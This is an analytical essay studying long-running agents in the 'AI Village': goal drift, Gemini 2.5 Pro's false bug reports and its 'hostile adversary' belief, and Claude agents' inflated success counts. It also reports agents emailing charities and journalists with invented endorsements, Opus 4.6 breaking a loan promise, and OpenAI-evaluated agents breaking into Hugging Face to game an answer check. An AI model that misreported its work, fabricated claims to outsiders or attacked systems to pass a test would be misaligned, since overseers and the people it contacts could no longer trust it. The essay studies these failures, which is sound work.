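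AI Digest says on its page that the detour lasted nine days, but it also dates the crisis to 24–26 November, and the goal ended on the 28th. The detour could have lasted nine days only if the repairs began in the first week.

Some agents kept to the goal much better than others. On 27 November Gemini 2.5 Pro and all the Claude Opus and Sonnet models published posts. o3 and GPT-5 had published nothing since the first day, and GPT-5.1 had published nothing since 19 November. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. It joined on 25 November, answered its readers' comments and, as Tekofsky reports, gained 98 subscribers in a week. It was the newest model and had almost no memories from earlier goals, so we can't tell from its record which of these kept it on task.

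A changed goal is the least likely explanation for why the agents helped o3, since several of them returned to their blogs. They seem to have responded to a colleague's problem because it appeared in the chat and looked urgent. Claude Opus 4.5 and others later called this "gullibility". They did not reach that conclusion entirely on their own, because a reader had used the word "gullible" in a question to Opus 4.5 the evening before it took up the subject.

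o3 is a different matter. Its memory from 28 November, the last day of the goal and also the day of its own retirement, describes its role as "DevOps custodian" (someone who looks after the systems that run software) for the poverty project. Under its mission it lists preserving proof that the agents' computers showed different versions of the same files, delivering a final archive, and publishing farewell documents. It doesn't mention finding an audience. Of all the episodes, this comes closest to a changed goal, because o3's own notes give it aims that the staff had not set. Still, a departing agent might be expected to write handover notes, and o3 had already called itself a custodian in the summer.

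### What evidence would tell the explanations apart

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) defines *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to deviate from an original objective, which covers both abandoning a goal and losing track of it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measures drift in a controlled environment where different objectives require mutually exclusive actions, so an agent's choices show which objective it is following.

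The games week was a little like this by accident. o3 could not play 2048 and scroll through its browser history at the same time, and its actions clearly show which task it put first. To find out why, a researcher would need to read o3's reasoning after the staff's reminder and rerun the week with a different memory. The table lists the results to expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | o3's reasoning after the reminder | Rerun with the old to-do items deleted | Rerun with a fresh copy of o3 |
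|---|---|---|---|
| Changed goal | Mentions the games but ranks them below the spreadsheet | Still neglects the games, if other notes contain the new priority | Plays the games |
| Failure to notice | Treats the spreadsheet as part of the current work, or leaves out the games | Plays the games | Plays the games |
| Habit from the start | Could take either form | Finds another spreadsheet to work on | Soon starts a spreadsheet |

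The explanations can also combine. An agent with a strong habit of keeping records will fill its memory with notes about unfinished record-keeping, which will make it easier for the agent to lose track of its next goal.

o3's detours lasted a few days in June, two weeks in July and August, and then nearly the whole games week. This is weak evidence that o3 got worse the longer it stayed, because the goals were different, and the benchmark goal gave o3 a legitimate spreadsheet to look after. The staff had also closed the chat to visitors during the shop competition, so fewer people could interrupt a pointless search. The trend was also uneven. In the first week of September, just after the hunt for the missing spreadsheet, o3 won a debating competition among the agents.

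The number of old tasks and self-awarded titles in o3's memory probably did grow, which could have produced more detours even if its underlying tendency stayed the same. AI Digest's records include short titles for o3's 2,614 computer sessions, such as "Rebuild final handoff tarball" (a tarball is an archive of files). Someone with access to the dataset could label each session as serving the assigned goal or not, then check whether the share of off-goal work rose from April to November. For now, the evidence suggests that o3 had this habit early on but doesn't establish that it grew.

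### GPT-5.2 and later cases

In February 2026, after the staff had removed o3, Tekofsky reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 "has not shown these failure modes", meaning that it had not invented resources or abandoned its goals for spreadsheets as o3 had. GPT-5.2 had then been in the Village for less than two months.

One earlier case is doubtful. In January the staff asked the agents to elect a leader, and the staff later said that all the GPT agents had gone off to run infrastructure for the election instead. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* gives the details for GPT-5, which drew up an elaborate timetable and a ballot form that it never published. The other agents voted in the chat instead. GPT-5.2 wrote scripts to check the game that the new leader chose as the week's project, which did serve the goal.

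GPT-5.2's later record is more mixed. On 6 July 2026 the staff gave it the goal of getting as many YouTube views as possible. It posted a few short videos, and then viewers who were not logged in began to see the message "Video unavailable". This was a real obstacle, but according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.2*, the agent stopped uploading and spent months collecting screenshots and hashes to document the fault. Its traffic figures showed about 188 views. In November, during a census of the world's AI agents, it audited dozens of contributions that nobody had asked it to check, until another agent told it to stop.

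GPT-5.2 thus avoided most of o3's inventions but showed a milder form of o3's other problem. This habit, too, dated from its first act in the Village, when it offered Gemini 2.5 Pro a file along with the file's hash, byte count and line count.

During the 2026 fundraiser, Tekofsky noticed another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, searching the Village's history again and again, which she compared to refreshing a mailbox. By November 2026, AI Digest's *GPT-5.1* shows session after session titled "Idle until explicit GPT-5.1 task". That agent's memory contained a rule that it should act only when a message named it and gave it a concrete task. It was following this rule, so its idleness doesn't by itself show that it had lost interest in the goal.

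In June 2026 the staff ran a week similar to the games week, telling sixteen agents to beat the hardest game they could. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) reports that most of them spent the four days playing. The main exception was DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote strategy guides with elaborate acronyms for other agents' games. It received an automated reminder six times to stop idling and work on the goal. DeepSeek was a text-only agent, so it had fewer games to choose from than the others, but it found some it could play, including Hunt the Wumpus.

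## Gemini 2.5 Pro's despair and the attempts to end it

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the longest-serving agent in the Village, and for much of its time there it has believed that its computer was broken. In July 2025 it published a plea for help, and in 2026 it wrote a manifesto about a hostile adversary inside the system. The staff persuaded it otherwise the first time, and the other agents did so the second time. This history is a better place to look for drift than the two fundraisers, because it follows a single agent with a continuing memory, while the fundraisers involved mostly different agents.

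### The merch store contest

On 26 June 2025 the staff told the four agents then in the Village to each open an online shop selling T-shirts and other merchandise, and to compete for the most profit. Visitors in the chat soon began inventing market news, including a government subsidy for goods with Japanese bears on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had planned a design of a neural network blooming like a flower, but dropped it for a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. It later recalled this in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, which the staff published with their corrections.

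Claude Opus 4 won easily. It wrote more than 25 promotional articles on Telegraph, a site where anyone can publish immediately without verifying an email address. The staff checked the shops' accounts and announced the results on 16 July, in a message that AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reproduces.

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
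| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |

Gemini's four orders show that it did list a product, contrary to the model-written summary in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*. According to the staff's corrections, Gemini had a shop 13 days before the contest ended (about 2 July) and put its T-shirt on sale five days before the end (about 10 July).

Gemini described the time in between as a series of system failures. It reported that a "Publish" button did not respond, that a drawing program opened whenever it tried to go on to the next step, and that it had lost access to the folder with its designs. Then, it said, its terminal (the window for typed commands) and its browser stopped working. According to the staff's notes, Gemini caused most of these problems itself. It tended to click in the wrong place or fill in a form incorrectly and then report a bug. But at one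 point a real fault in the scaffold did affect its terminal, according to the same notes.

The other agents made similar mistakes. Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that seemed broken, and tried other platforms, until a visitor explained that its store name was too long. Opus then opened its shop and moved on. Gemini's failures continued, and it began to describe its whole situation in terms of them.

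### The plea for help and the repair

On 9 July, minutes after running into trouble with Gmail, Gemini published an article on Telegraph called "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". Carrigan's *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs* quotes a passage in which Gemini described itself as "paralyzed", unable to create a product or contact the administrators. It blamed "a fundamentally broken environment" and denied that its strategy or effort was at fault.

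Part of the plea was true, since Gemini had not yet put its T-shirt on sale. But Gemini was not cut off from help. It had already emailed the staff's help desk and ignored their reply.

Carrigan wonders whether this was the first well-documented case of a language model posting a public message without a direct instruction. The wording was certainly unusual, but publishing the article was less so, because the agents were promoting their shops online and Claude Opus 4 was using the same site. A public post was also a sensible way to reach the staff for an agent that believed its email had failed.

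Two people came to help the next day. One of them, Zak, found that Gemini was incorrectly using the tool that looks up a button's position on the screen, so its clicks were landing on the wrong things. Gemini's computer was also fully restarted. Tekofsky describes the conversation with Gemini as a pep talk, and as possibly the first mental health intervention for an AI. Gemini's T-shirt went on sale around this time. Because the restart, the diagnosis and the encouragement all came together, it is unclear which of them led to the improvement.

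Gemini accepted the diagnosis only in part. In the account it wrote after the contest, it called the discovery of its misclicks humbling, but two sentences later it blamed "more bugs on other platforms". It proposed giving its $22 profit to a project for making browsers more stable. On 17 July it emailed the help desk again about "critical" faults. A visitor discovered that the shop's "Continue" button would not work because Gemini was trying to sell shirts for less than the printing company charged to make them.

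The encouragement seems to have had more effect on how Gemini responded to its supposed bugs. Tekofsky reports that it stopped giving up. Its memory came to include reminders not to get discouraged and not to blame technical problems on outside causes. She notes that how an agent describes itself affects what it gets done. A discouraged Gemini would abandon an attempt to read its email, while one that saw itself as a plucky hero fighting bugs might eventually succeed. But Gemini still believed in the bugs, and by late summer it had convinced the other agents too.

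### How recorded errors build up

Tekofsky attributes the persistence of this belief to Gemini's memory. Suppose Gemini tries to press "Publish" but clicks slightly too low, so nothing happens. The screenshot is consistent with either a missed click or a faulty website, and Gemini concludes that the website is faulty. When it next consolidates its memory, it writes "Publish button unresponsive (platform bug)", and every later prompt includes that note.

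When another click fails, the note makes a bug seem a little more likely than it did the first time. Gemini records a second bug, which makes a third seem more likely. In Tekofsky's example, the memory eventually lists 37 interface errors, and the next misclick looks like the thirty-eighth. Gemini wrote the later entries partly because it had read the earlier ones, so they are not independent evidence, even though they seem to confirm one another.

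When a member of staff explains that the interface is fine and that Gemini clicked in the wrong place, this adds one line to the memory. If an agent judged its interface by counting entries, the share that reported bugs would fall from 100% to about 97% (37 out of 38). Language models tend to continue in line with their prompt rather than count entries, and nearly everything in this prompt suggests that the interface has bugs.

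Shortening the memory can make the problem worse. "The interface is unreliable" is a fair summary of those 38 lines, but a summary could easily leave out the correction. The general claim is also harder to disprove than the separate entries, because Gemini could test whether a particular button works, but one working button wouldn't show that the interface is reliable.

This account probably explains a good deal, but a later episode shows it is incomplete. On 9 December 2025 the Village's director told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Gemini recorded this correction as "The Great Misinterpretation" and wrote that all the faults it had named and catalogued came from its own mistakes. The correction so had a prominent place in its memory. Yet in a later chess tournament Gemini asked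 the help desk to fix "game-breaking bugs".

Something besides the balance of entries must have kept the belief going. One likely cause is that Gemini kept misclicking, so it constantly had new failures to explain. The model may also be inclined to blame its surroundings regardless of what its memory contains. Gemini 3 Pro, a separate agent with its own memory, behaved similarly. When the director remarked that Gemini models were especially prone to mistaking their errors for bugs, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. The bugs could not be reproduced, and the agent then wrote in its memory that it had disproved them itself. This is only modest evidence for a shared inclination, because Gemini 3 Pro had been reading the older agent's bug reports in the chat.

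### From bugs to an adversary

Kozobarich and Horwitz, who followed the Village as outsiders, call the Gemini of late 2025 the Village's "Bug Czar". Gemini led the other agents through a week of debugging in which they documented 26 supposed bugs. It gave its problems names such as "The Schrodinger's Repository". During the Substack goal it published 17 posts, two of them titled "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure".

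Gemini also began to write as if something were working against it, describing "systemic hostility" and security barriers that adapted to its efforts. When it asked for help during the chess tournament, the staff replied that it was the last day and that Gemini could do its best with workarounds. Gemini called their behaviour "deeply disappointing", withdrew, and appointed itself historian of the event's failures.

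By June 2026, Gemini blamed its problems on a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". It claimed "irrefutable proof" of this adversary in its "Hostile Environment Manifesto", which is quoted in AI Village's *Saving Gemini*. It also built a simulation in which people could experience its situation, and it kept repeating the phrase "The watch is unbroken".

The goal that week was to beat a hard game, and Gemini was supposed to be playing *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a text adventure. According to the model-written summary in AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), Gemini did not play and instead documented 58 attacks on its system. It then tried to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, to publish the manifesto there. When the installation went badly, Gemini concluded that the adversary was blocking its network connection.

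### The intervention of 22 June 2026

On 22 June the staff made "Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!" the goal for the whole Village. They gave the other agents a way to take over Gemini's computer, and Gemini could ask them to do so. They also told these agents to stick to what they thought was logical and real, so that they would not play along with Gemini out of kindness.

Gemini accepted the offer because it wanted help breaking through the "blockade." It was searching the web for a program that could change its firewall, the software that controls network traffic. The search worked normally, but Gemini decided that its choice of words had gotten past the adversary's keyword filter, so it took even a working connection as evidence of an attack.

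Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini might be wrong. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged it to leave the firewall alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told it bluntly that the siege was imaginary. Gemini proposed to prove its case with Firestarter, an old firewall program. Opus 4.6 pointed out that the blocked connections the program displayed were ordinary firewall behaviour.

Several agents asked Gemini to fetch something from the internet with curl, a basic command-line tool, and to simulate a software installation to check whether its computer could obtain everything the installation needed. If the blockade were real, both tests should have failed. Both succeeded, and Gemini announced, "I am formally retracting my 'hostile adversary' framework."

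AI Village puts the recovery at nine minutes, and AI Digest's summary puts it at about three hours. The nine minutes seem to cover only the conversation up to Gemini's change of mind, while the three hours also include the rest of the afternoon, when the agents installed Hyphanet and Gemini used it to publish "A New Doctrine", a page about its retraction. The installation was slow partly because several agents were typing on Gemini's computer at once.

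The tests are the most obvious reason this correction went better than the earlier ones. In July and December 2025, people had explained to Gemini what it was doing wrong, whereas this time it produced the contrary evidence itself. But it was also facing fifteen agents, nearly all of whom disagreed with it, and it usually gives way to other agents. According to AI Digest's profile, Gemini agreed to 96% of 450 requests from others. Its retraction on the day could therefore have been mere compliance. The full correction was still in its memory a week later, which is stronger evidence that something changed.

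### Whether the recovery lasted

After the intervention, Gemini accepted the Village's goals again, but it was no better at achieving them. AI Village observed that Gemini now blamed bugs for everything it had previously blamed on an adversary. Gemini had also blamed bugs the previous summer.

That assessment dates from early July 2026. AI Digest's profile, which a model updated in late November, is less favourable and states that the retraction "didn't hold for long". It does not date a relapse or say whether Gemini returned to the full theory of an intelligent adversary, but it describes recent false alarms. Gemini twice panicked that all its code projects had disappeared, when it had misread a list. It also reported that a website's search function was completely broken, then admitted that its testing method had been flawed.

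Both accounts can be right. The correction may have survived in memory for a week and later faded, or Gemini may have permanently stopped believing in an adversary but kept the habit of blaming its tools. Its November memory slightly favours the second possibility. In the published part, Gemini mentions a "critical GUI failure" (a failure of the graphical interface), but it attributes four rejected pieces of work to its own overconfidence and does not mention an adversary.

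A change in Gemini's work also makes the recovery hard to judge. On 6 July, two weeks after the intervention, its goal became writing a web serial. It pasted chapters into the chat and Claude Opus 4.8 published them, so for months another agent handled the part that had always caused trouble. Fewer complaints about sabotage over that period would not show that Gemini had learned to interpret a misclick correctly. The AI census in November was a better test because Gemini had to use shared software again, and it wrongly reported the broken search function during that project.

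### What "despair" describes

"Despair" is a good description of what Gemini wrote. When the staff introduced *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts* to readers, they expressly set aside the separate question of whether Gemini felt anything.

*Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of seven model families, including Gemini, shows how researchers can investigate such language without answering that question. Some of the tests give a model a number puzzle that has no solution and continue the conversation for several turns. The researchers rate the emotional distress in the model's responses from 0 to 10, from mild apologies to incoherent breakdown. They define distress as explicit expressions of frustration, despair, self-deprecation and similar negative emotions, so Gemini's plea contained distress by their definition, whatever was going on inside the model.

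Emotional language can also be connected to a model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts, and these influence how often it cheats or resorts to blackmail in tests. The same may not be true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even if such representations influence a model's behaviour, that does not establish that the model feels something.

Gemini writes about most things dramatically, which makes its text harder to interpret. In November 2026, when it wrongly came to believe that Google might soon retire its model, it wrote a calm farewell and afterwards announced that it had "made peace with my own erasure". The desperate tone of its bug reports may therefore reflect its usual style more than how bad things were.

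Gemini's chain of thought does not settle the matter either. In early 2026 Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that its visible reasoning had become relaxed and slangy, with "easy peasy" as a favourite phrase. The reasoning often described a problem as a simple misclick while Gemini kept reporting bugs in the chat. During one competition, Gemini congratulated its rivals in public while its visible reasoning called two of them "smug bastards". The observers suspect that the visible reasoning is a summary written by a second, smaller model, which adds a personality of its own. If so, the resentment may have come from that model. If not, Gemini may sometimes have known that it had misclicked and reported a bug anyway, which would be dishonesty rather than a false belief.

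### Did Gemini drift?

Gemini's conduct seems to have changed over the long run. In the summer of 2025 it complained about faulty buttons and a broken computer. By the end of the year it was naming and cataloguing the faults, and in June 2026 it attributed them to an intelligent enemy. It kept the same name and memory throughout, and its later claims built on the earlier ones. This fits the definition of behavioural drift well, although Gemini had been blaming bugs since at least the first day of the merch contest.

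Early in the contest, the staff also closed the chat to visitors, and Tekofsky dates the start of Gemini's breakdown to that change. Visitors had often spotted an agent's mistake before the agent did, so closing the chat probably let more false bug reports stand. But the closure cannot explain Gemini's habit of making them. On the first day, with visitors present, Gemini had already blamed Firefox's password manager for a problem with a sign-up form, and the staff later found that the password manager wasn't involved. The complaint about the "Continue" button came the day after the chat reopened.

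Gemini's terminal did have a real fault, which gave the agent some reason to suspect others. Its graphical interface also failed at least once in 2026, and according to AI Digest's profile, some of its difficulties with browsers and typing were real. Gemini's belief exaggerated real problems, which may have made it harder to correct.

Another confound is the scaffold's special instruction to Gemini agents to look up a button's coordinates before clicking. It may have reduced misclicks, and it also put a reminder of the real problem in every prompt.

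The model behind Gemini may have changed during its first months in the Village. Gemini joined on 24 April 2025. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) announced an updated version on 6 May, and Google followed it with another in June. According to *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605*, support for the May version was due to end on 19 June, a week before the merch contest. Google also said it had changed the style and structure of the June model's responses. If the Village moved to each new version as it came out, the Gemini that published the plea in July was not the model that had joined in April, and Google's updates could have caused part of the change in tone.

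This objection is weaker for the period from July 2025 onwards, because Google had replaced its previews with a general release by then. But the new summaries of Gemini's reasoning may themselves have affected its behavior. If the scaffold puts only the summary into Gemini's next prompt, the second model that writes the summary can influence what Gemini does.

There is much less evidence of value drift. A false belief explains most of what Gemini did. An agent that thinks an enemy controls its network has good reason to attack the firewall, warn others and put off a text adventure, even if its goals have not changed. After the intervention, Gemini gave up the belief and returned to the Village's goals, which supports this reading. If it had come to value the struggle for its own sake, a successful download probably would not have been enough to make it stop.

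The chess tournament fits this explanation less well. In its visible chain of thought after it withdrew, Gemini seemed to look forward to the other agents' "fresh disasters", as if being proved right had become more important to it than playing. This might be a small change in its priorities. But a summarising model may have written the visible chain of thought, and the episode was too short to count as a lasting change.

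### The study of compounding misalignment

A guest study published by AI Digest draws a stronger conclusion, presenting Gemini's time in the Village as a "natural case study of compounding misalignment". Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the people responsible for an agent intend, and it compounds when one departure makes the next more likely. The case study is natural because it uses events from the Village's history rather than a purpose-built experiment. The Village's staff have since endorsed the conclusion of a deeper analysis, apparently this one, that despair did push Gemini into misalignment.

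Gemini's history contains plausible links in such a chain. It recorded nonexistent bugs in its memory, which led it to suspect sabotage, and the suspicion led it to neglect its assigned game and try to get past a firewall. Its reports also misled other agents, who then confirmed them. Misalignment could compound in this way without any change in Gemini's values, because the term as used here includes harmful conduct that results from a false belief.

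The role of despair is harder to establish. Gemini was blaming bugs before it wrote anything desperate, so the belief that its computer was broken may have caused both the desperate language and the misconduct. In June 2026 it also sounded more like a soldier than a victim. Researchers could test the effect of despair by starting several copies of Gemini from the same memory, but with the emotional language removed for some copies and the list of bugs kept for all of them. If the edited copies ignored their goals as often as the others, despair would have contributed little to the misconduct.

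### Impossible goals and the Hugging Face incident

The staff returned to Gemini's despair after an incident outside the Village. In 2026, during evaluations at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the ExploitGym test set. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their answers, one that OpenAI never ran.

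The Village's staff noted that their own agents had also faced impossible goals, such as reducing global poverty and global suffering, and that none had turned to desperate measures. They suggested that because the Village does not reward or select its agents for success, and the agents probably know this, failure does not put them into a state of despair that leads to misconduct.

The staff's main supporting evidence is Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gets into difficulties on both easy and hard tasks, so they suggest that simply being a long-running agent is an impossible task for it. Under their hypothesis, an agent in that position would despair and misbehave, as Gemini did.

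The example may show that despair can lead to misconduct, but it counts against the hypothesis's other claim, that agents avoid despair when nobody rewards them for success, because nobody rewarded Gemini either. The staff would need to explain why the absence of rewards protected the other agents but not Gemini.

The Village's large goals also differ from an unsolvable test. An agent can always do something about poverty, such as building a website, and report progress without getting any signal that it has failed. In ExploitGym, a grader would judge the result, and cheating might appear to be the only way to pass. So rewards may matter less than a clear verdict of failure. The Village's models were also rewarded for success when their companies trained them, and they may have kept habits from that training.

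The set-ups differ in other ways that could explain the result. The Village runs 27 agents with security safeguards always on, open internet access and a help desk they can write to. OpenAI's agents mostly had no sanctioned internet access and no way to reach the researchers, and some ran without those safeguards. Village agents have also broken rules, even with no reward at stake and no impossible task to push them to it. The staff report that GPT-5.5 cheated at Wordle, and that in a chess tournament only the Claude agents refused to let a chess program play for them.

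Researchers could test the staff's explanation directly by giving Village agents an unsolvable task with a visible score and telling only half of them that the score would decide which agents stayed. More cheating in that half would support the explanation. If both halves cheated equally often, something else would have to account for the difference between the Village and OpenAI's agents.

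## The Claude models' inflated results and false claims to outsiders

Gemini 2.5 Pro reported faults that did not exist, while the Claude agents more often reported successes that had not happened. They made these claims at first to the staff and each other, and then, in the autumn of 2025, to charities and journalists. Some of the claims grew from one message to the next, as one would expect if an agent gradually stopped caring about the truth.

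### Claude Opus 4's 52 benchmarks

For the first ten days of the July and August 2025 benchmark goal, the agents mostly wrote documents about the tests they were supposed to take. On 28 July the staff urged them to do something, and Claude Opus 4 began producing small web programs. AI Digest reports 30 completed benchmarks by 1 August and 50 by 7 August. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* gives a final count of 52, with what Opus 4 called a "100% success rate".

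Tekofsky found that Opus 4 had done only a fraction of the benchmarks it claimed. It often wrote a description of the work instead of doing it, or built a web page with nothing working behind it. In one case it made a superficial attempt to test a program, gave up, and reported success along with features the program did not have. Tekofsky doesn't give the true number, but the pace alone was suspicious. On 1 August, Opus 4 claimed 11 benchmarks, including a podcast series and a library of 51 resources. The Village ran for three hours a day at the time, which leaves about 16 minutes for each benchmark.

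The inflated count then appeared on AI Digest's own pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary of the goal and Opus 4's profile, and both present the benchmarks as completed. The summary also credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an operating system for robots. This is apparently the project in which, according to Tekofsky, the agent claimed to have a working robot controller although it had not run a test and did not have a robot.

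Both agents had made similar claims during the merch contest. Opus 4 noticed odd prices and wrote several articles about a "mystery discount" that did not exist, and its competitor o3 published an exposé. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent promotional emails and set up landing pages for its shop, but a fan wrote to tell it that none of this had happened.

An agent may believe a false report of its own success. During the games week in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 announced that it was winning at mahjong, although it never matched a pair of tiles. In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky describes a Claude agent, presumably the same one, that praised its own moves in its chain of thought while the board did not change. If it had been trying to fool other people, its reasoning would probably have mentioned the real board. Claude 3.7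 Sonnet's claim to have tested its robot controller is harder to excuse as an honest mistake, because no misread screenshot could have suggested that a test on a robot had taken place.

### The outreach emails

On 20 October 2025 the staff asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which welfare benefits a person is eligible for, and the Claude agents set out to promote it to charities. From 3 November the goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. The agents built a copy of Connections, a word game from the *New York Times*, and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

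Over about two weeks, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to send roughly 300 emails for the two projects. They made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails, perhaps one in ten, reached anyone. Most of the 300 contained false claims, but Tekofsky doesn't say how many of the delivered ones did. AI Digest's timeline gives lower counts, with more than 50 charities contacted and more than 120 emails sent about the game. A model wrote both timeline entries, and the one about the game dates from when the agents were still working on it.

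The timeline also states that no charity replied, but two representatives of Heifer International did, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Sonnet 4.5. Both turned the agents down. Opus 4.1 understood its reply, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and that this showed its staff had reviewed the tool. According to Tekofsky, the representative had written only that Heifer could not accept the request and that its selection process was complex. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this gave them "social proof".

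The agents exaggerated the claim further as they wrote more emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable and had tested how fast it loaded, though o3 had run that test. Later it named Heifer's senior director as the tester. Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two more charities were about to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added that Heifer had praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes. Opus 4.1 began by combining its own refusal with Sonnet's "social proof", and after dozens of emails was describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Kozobarich quotes a version in which Heifer's teams were using it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

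The false claims in the emails about the puzzle game are more revealing, because no misread reply prompted them. The emails were mostly accurate at first, but after about five to ten of them the agents began inventing things. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers used it as a warm-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials and user numbers. Sonnet 4.5, the exception, made things up from its first email, claiming to have followed a YouTube channel "for years".

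It is unclear whether the Claude models were worse than the others. GPT-5 sent only seven emails, but it too misrepresented Heifer's response and invented endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote seven, all truthful, and Tekofsky calls it the most honest agent up to that point. But most of the Claude agents were still accurate about the game after seven emails, so Gemini might have started making false claims too if it had sent more.

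Agents outside the Village have made similar false claims. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes how Grok, xAI's model, told users over several months about nonexistent review queues and ticket numbers for their edits to an online encyclopedia. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents working in realistic conditions, several agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

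### The search for stated intent

When Tekofsky first wrote about the emails, the team had found no case in which an agent stated in its chain of thought that it would lie and then did so. The emails and o3's inventions led to a larger search. The team reviewed 109,000 summaries of chains of thought and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did it. For example, agents reported made-up web addresses or actions they never took.

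Tekofsky's very short published account of this search leaves out how the team picked and checked candidates and which models the 64 cases came from. Reading every summary would take about 300 hours at ten seconds each, so the team may well have used a language model or a keyword search to make the first selection. Either method could miss cases, and AI Digest has not published an estimate of how many. Without a breakdown by model, the 64 cases aren't evidence against the Claude agents in particular, since most of them could have come from o3.

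The search found 64 cases in 109,000 summaries, or about 0.06%. This figure doesn't measure how often agents made false statements, because the summaries also cover steps in which an agent tells no one anything, such as scrolling down a page. The 64 cases also leave out falsehoods without a stated intent, which include those in the emails, as far as Tekofsky could tell when she first examined them. If more than half of the 300 emails contained false claims, four agents wrote over 150 such emails in two weeks, more than twice the number of cases in the whole search.

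The true rate of deliberate deception could be higher or lower than 0.06%. An agent can intend to deceive without writing it down, and a summary can leave the intention out. But some of the 64 cases may not have been attempts to deceive anyone. o3 called some of its invented data "synthetic" in its own memory, which looks more like filling a gap than planning a lie. The count also depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers judged borderline cases. Before inventing user numbers for the game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance" in its chain of thought. It gave a reason for including numbers but didn't write that they would be false.

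Researchers can avoid this problem by defining deception by what an agent does. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that meet an obstacle, conceal their failure and do something nobody requested without reporting it. In the Village, researchers could compare each of Opus 4's 52 reports with what it had built to find the rate of false reports. Searching for stated intent cannot provide that rate.

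### Later Claude agents and the unpaid loan

Later Claude agents still made false reports but corrected more of them in public. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that Opus 4.5 often typed an email and never clicked "Send". It numbered these mistakes, reaching "False Completion Instance #4", and kept making them. When a reader found seven errors in one of its posts, it published a correction. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports that Opus 4.7 twice withdrew summaries it had not checked against the records. These are different models from the ones that wrote to Heifer. They also had fewer chances to mislead strangers, because the staff had by then restricted unsolicited outreach.

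In the most serious later case, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to repay a loan after promising to. In the summer of 2026, it was trying to earn as much as possible on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events with play money called mana (Ṁ). AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model started with Ṁ500 and accepted a loan of Ṁ5,000, which Opus 4.5 had relayed. On 5 August it wrote "I absolutely intend to repay". On 7 August it refused, and it bet against its own repayment to make a profit.

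*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by an outside observer, floomf2653, reconstructs the two days from the Village's recordings. On the morning of 6 August, Opus 4.6 noticed that the loan was due the next day and that all its money was tied up in bets. Some of these were on the tennis player Jannik Sinner, for whom it had hallucinated two Grand Slam titles. It considered selling those bets at a loss. Early that afternoon, someone got into its account and sent most of its free mana away, though Opus 4.6 later got the mana back.

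GLM-5.2, an agent whose goal was the wellbeing of the other agents, then began monitoring the messages that Manifold users sent to Opus 4.6. At 3:24 pm it warned of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". At 3:57 pm Opus 4.6 edited its memory, changing a rule about ignoring spam to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". One user sent it Ṁ5,000 to repay the loan. The next day Opus 4.6 said that it would not repay even if someone gave it the full amount, because doing so would "directly contradict my goal".

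floomf2653 argues that the theft, GLM-5.2's warning and the new line in memory led directly to the refusal. The timing fits. But Opus 4.6 justified its refusal by its goal, and repaying had been bad for that goal from the start. The conflict may simply have become real when the loan fell due. Researchers could test this by starting several copies of Opus 4.6 from its memory of 6 August, half of them with the old line about spam restored. If only those copies repaid, the edit would be the likely cause.

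The promise was probably sincere when Opus 4.6 made it. *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, separates an agent's private intention, public announcement and final action to find out whether the agent was already planning to break its word when it made a promise. Opus 4.6's reasoning on 6 August, when it considered taking a loss to pay, suggests that it had no such plan. The loan was therefore a different kind of failure from the emails, which were false when the agents wrote them.

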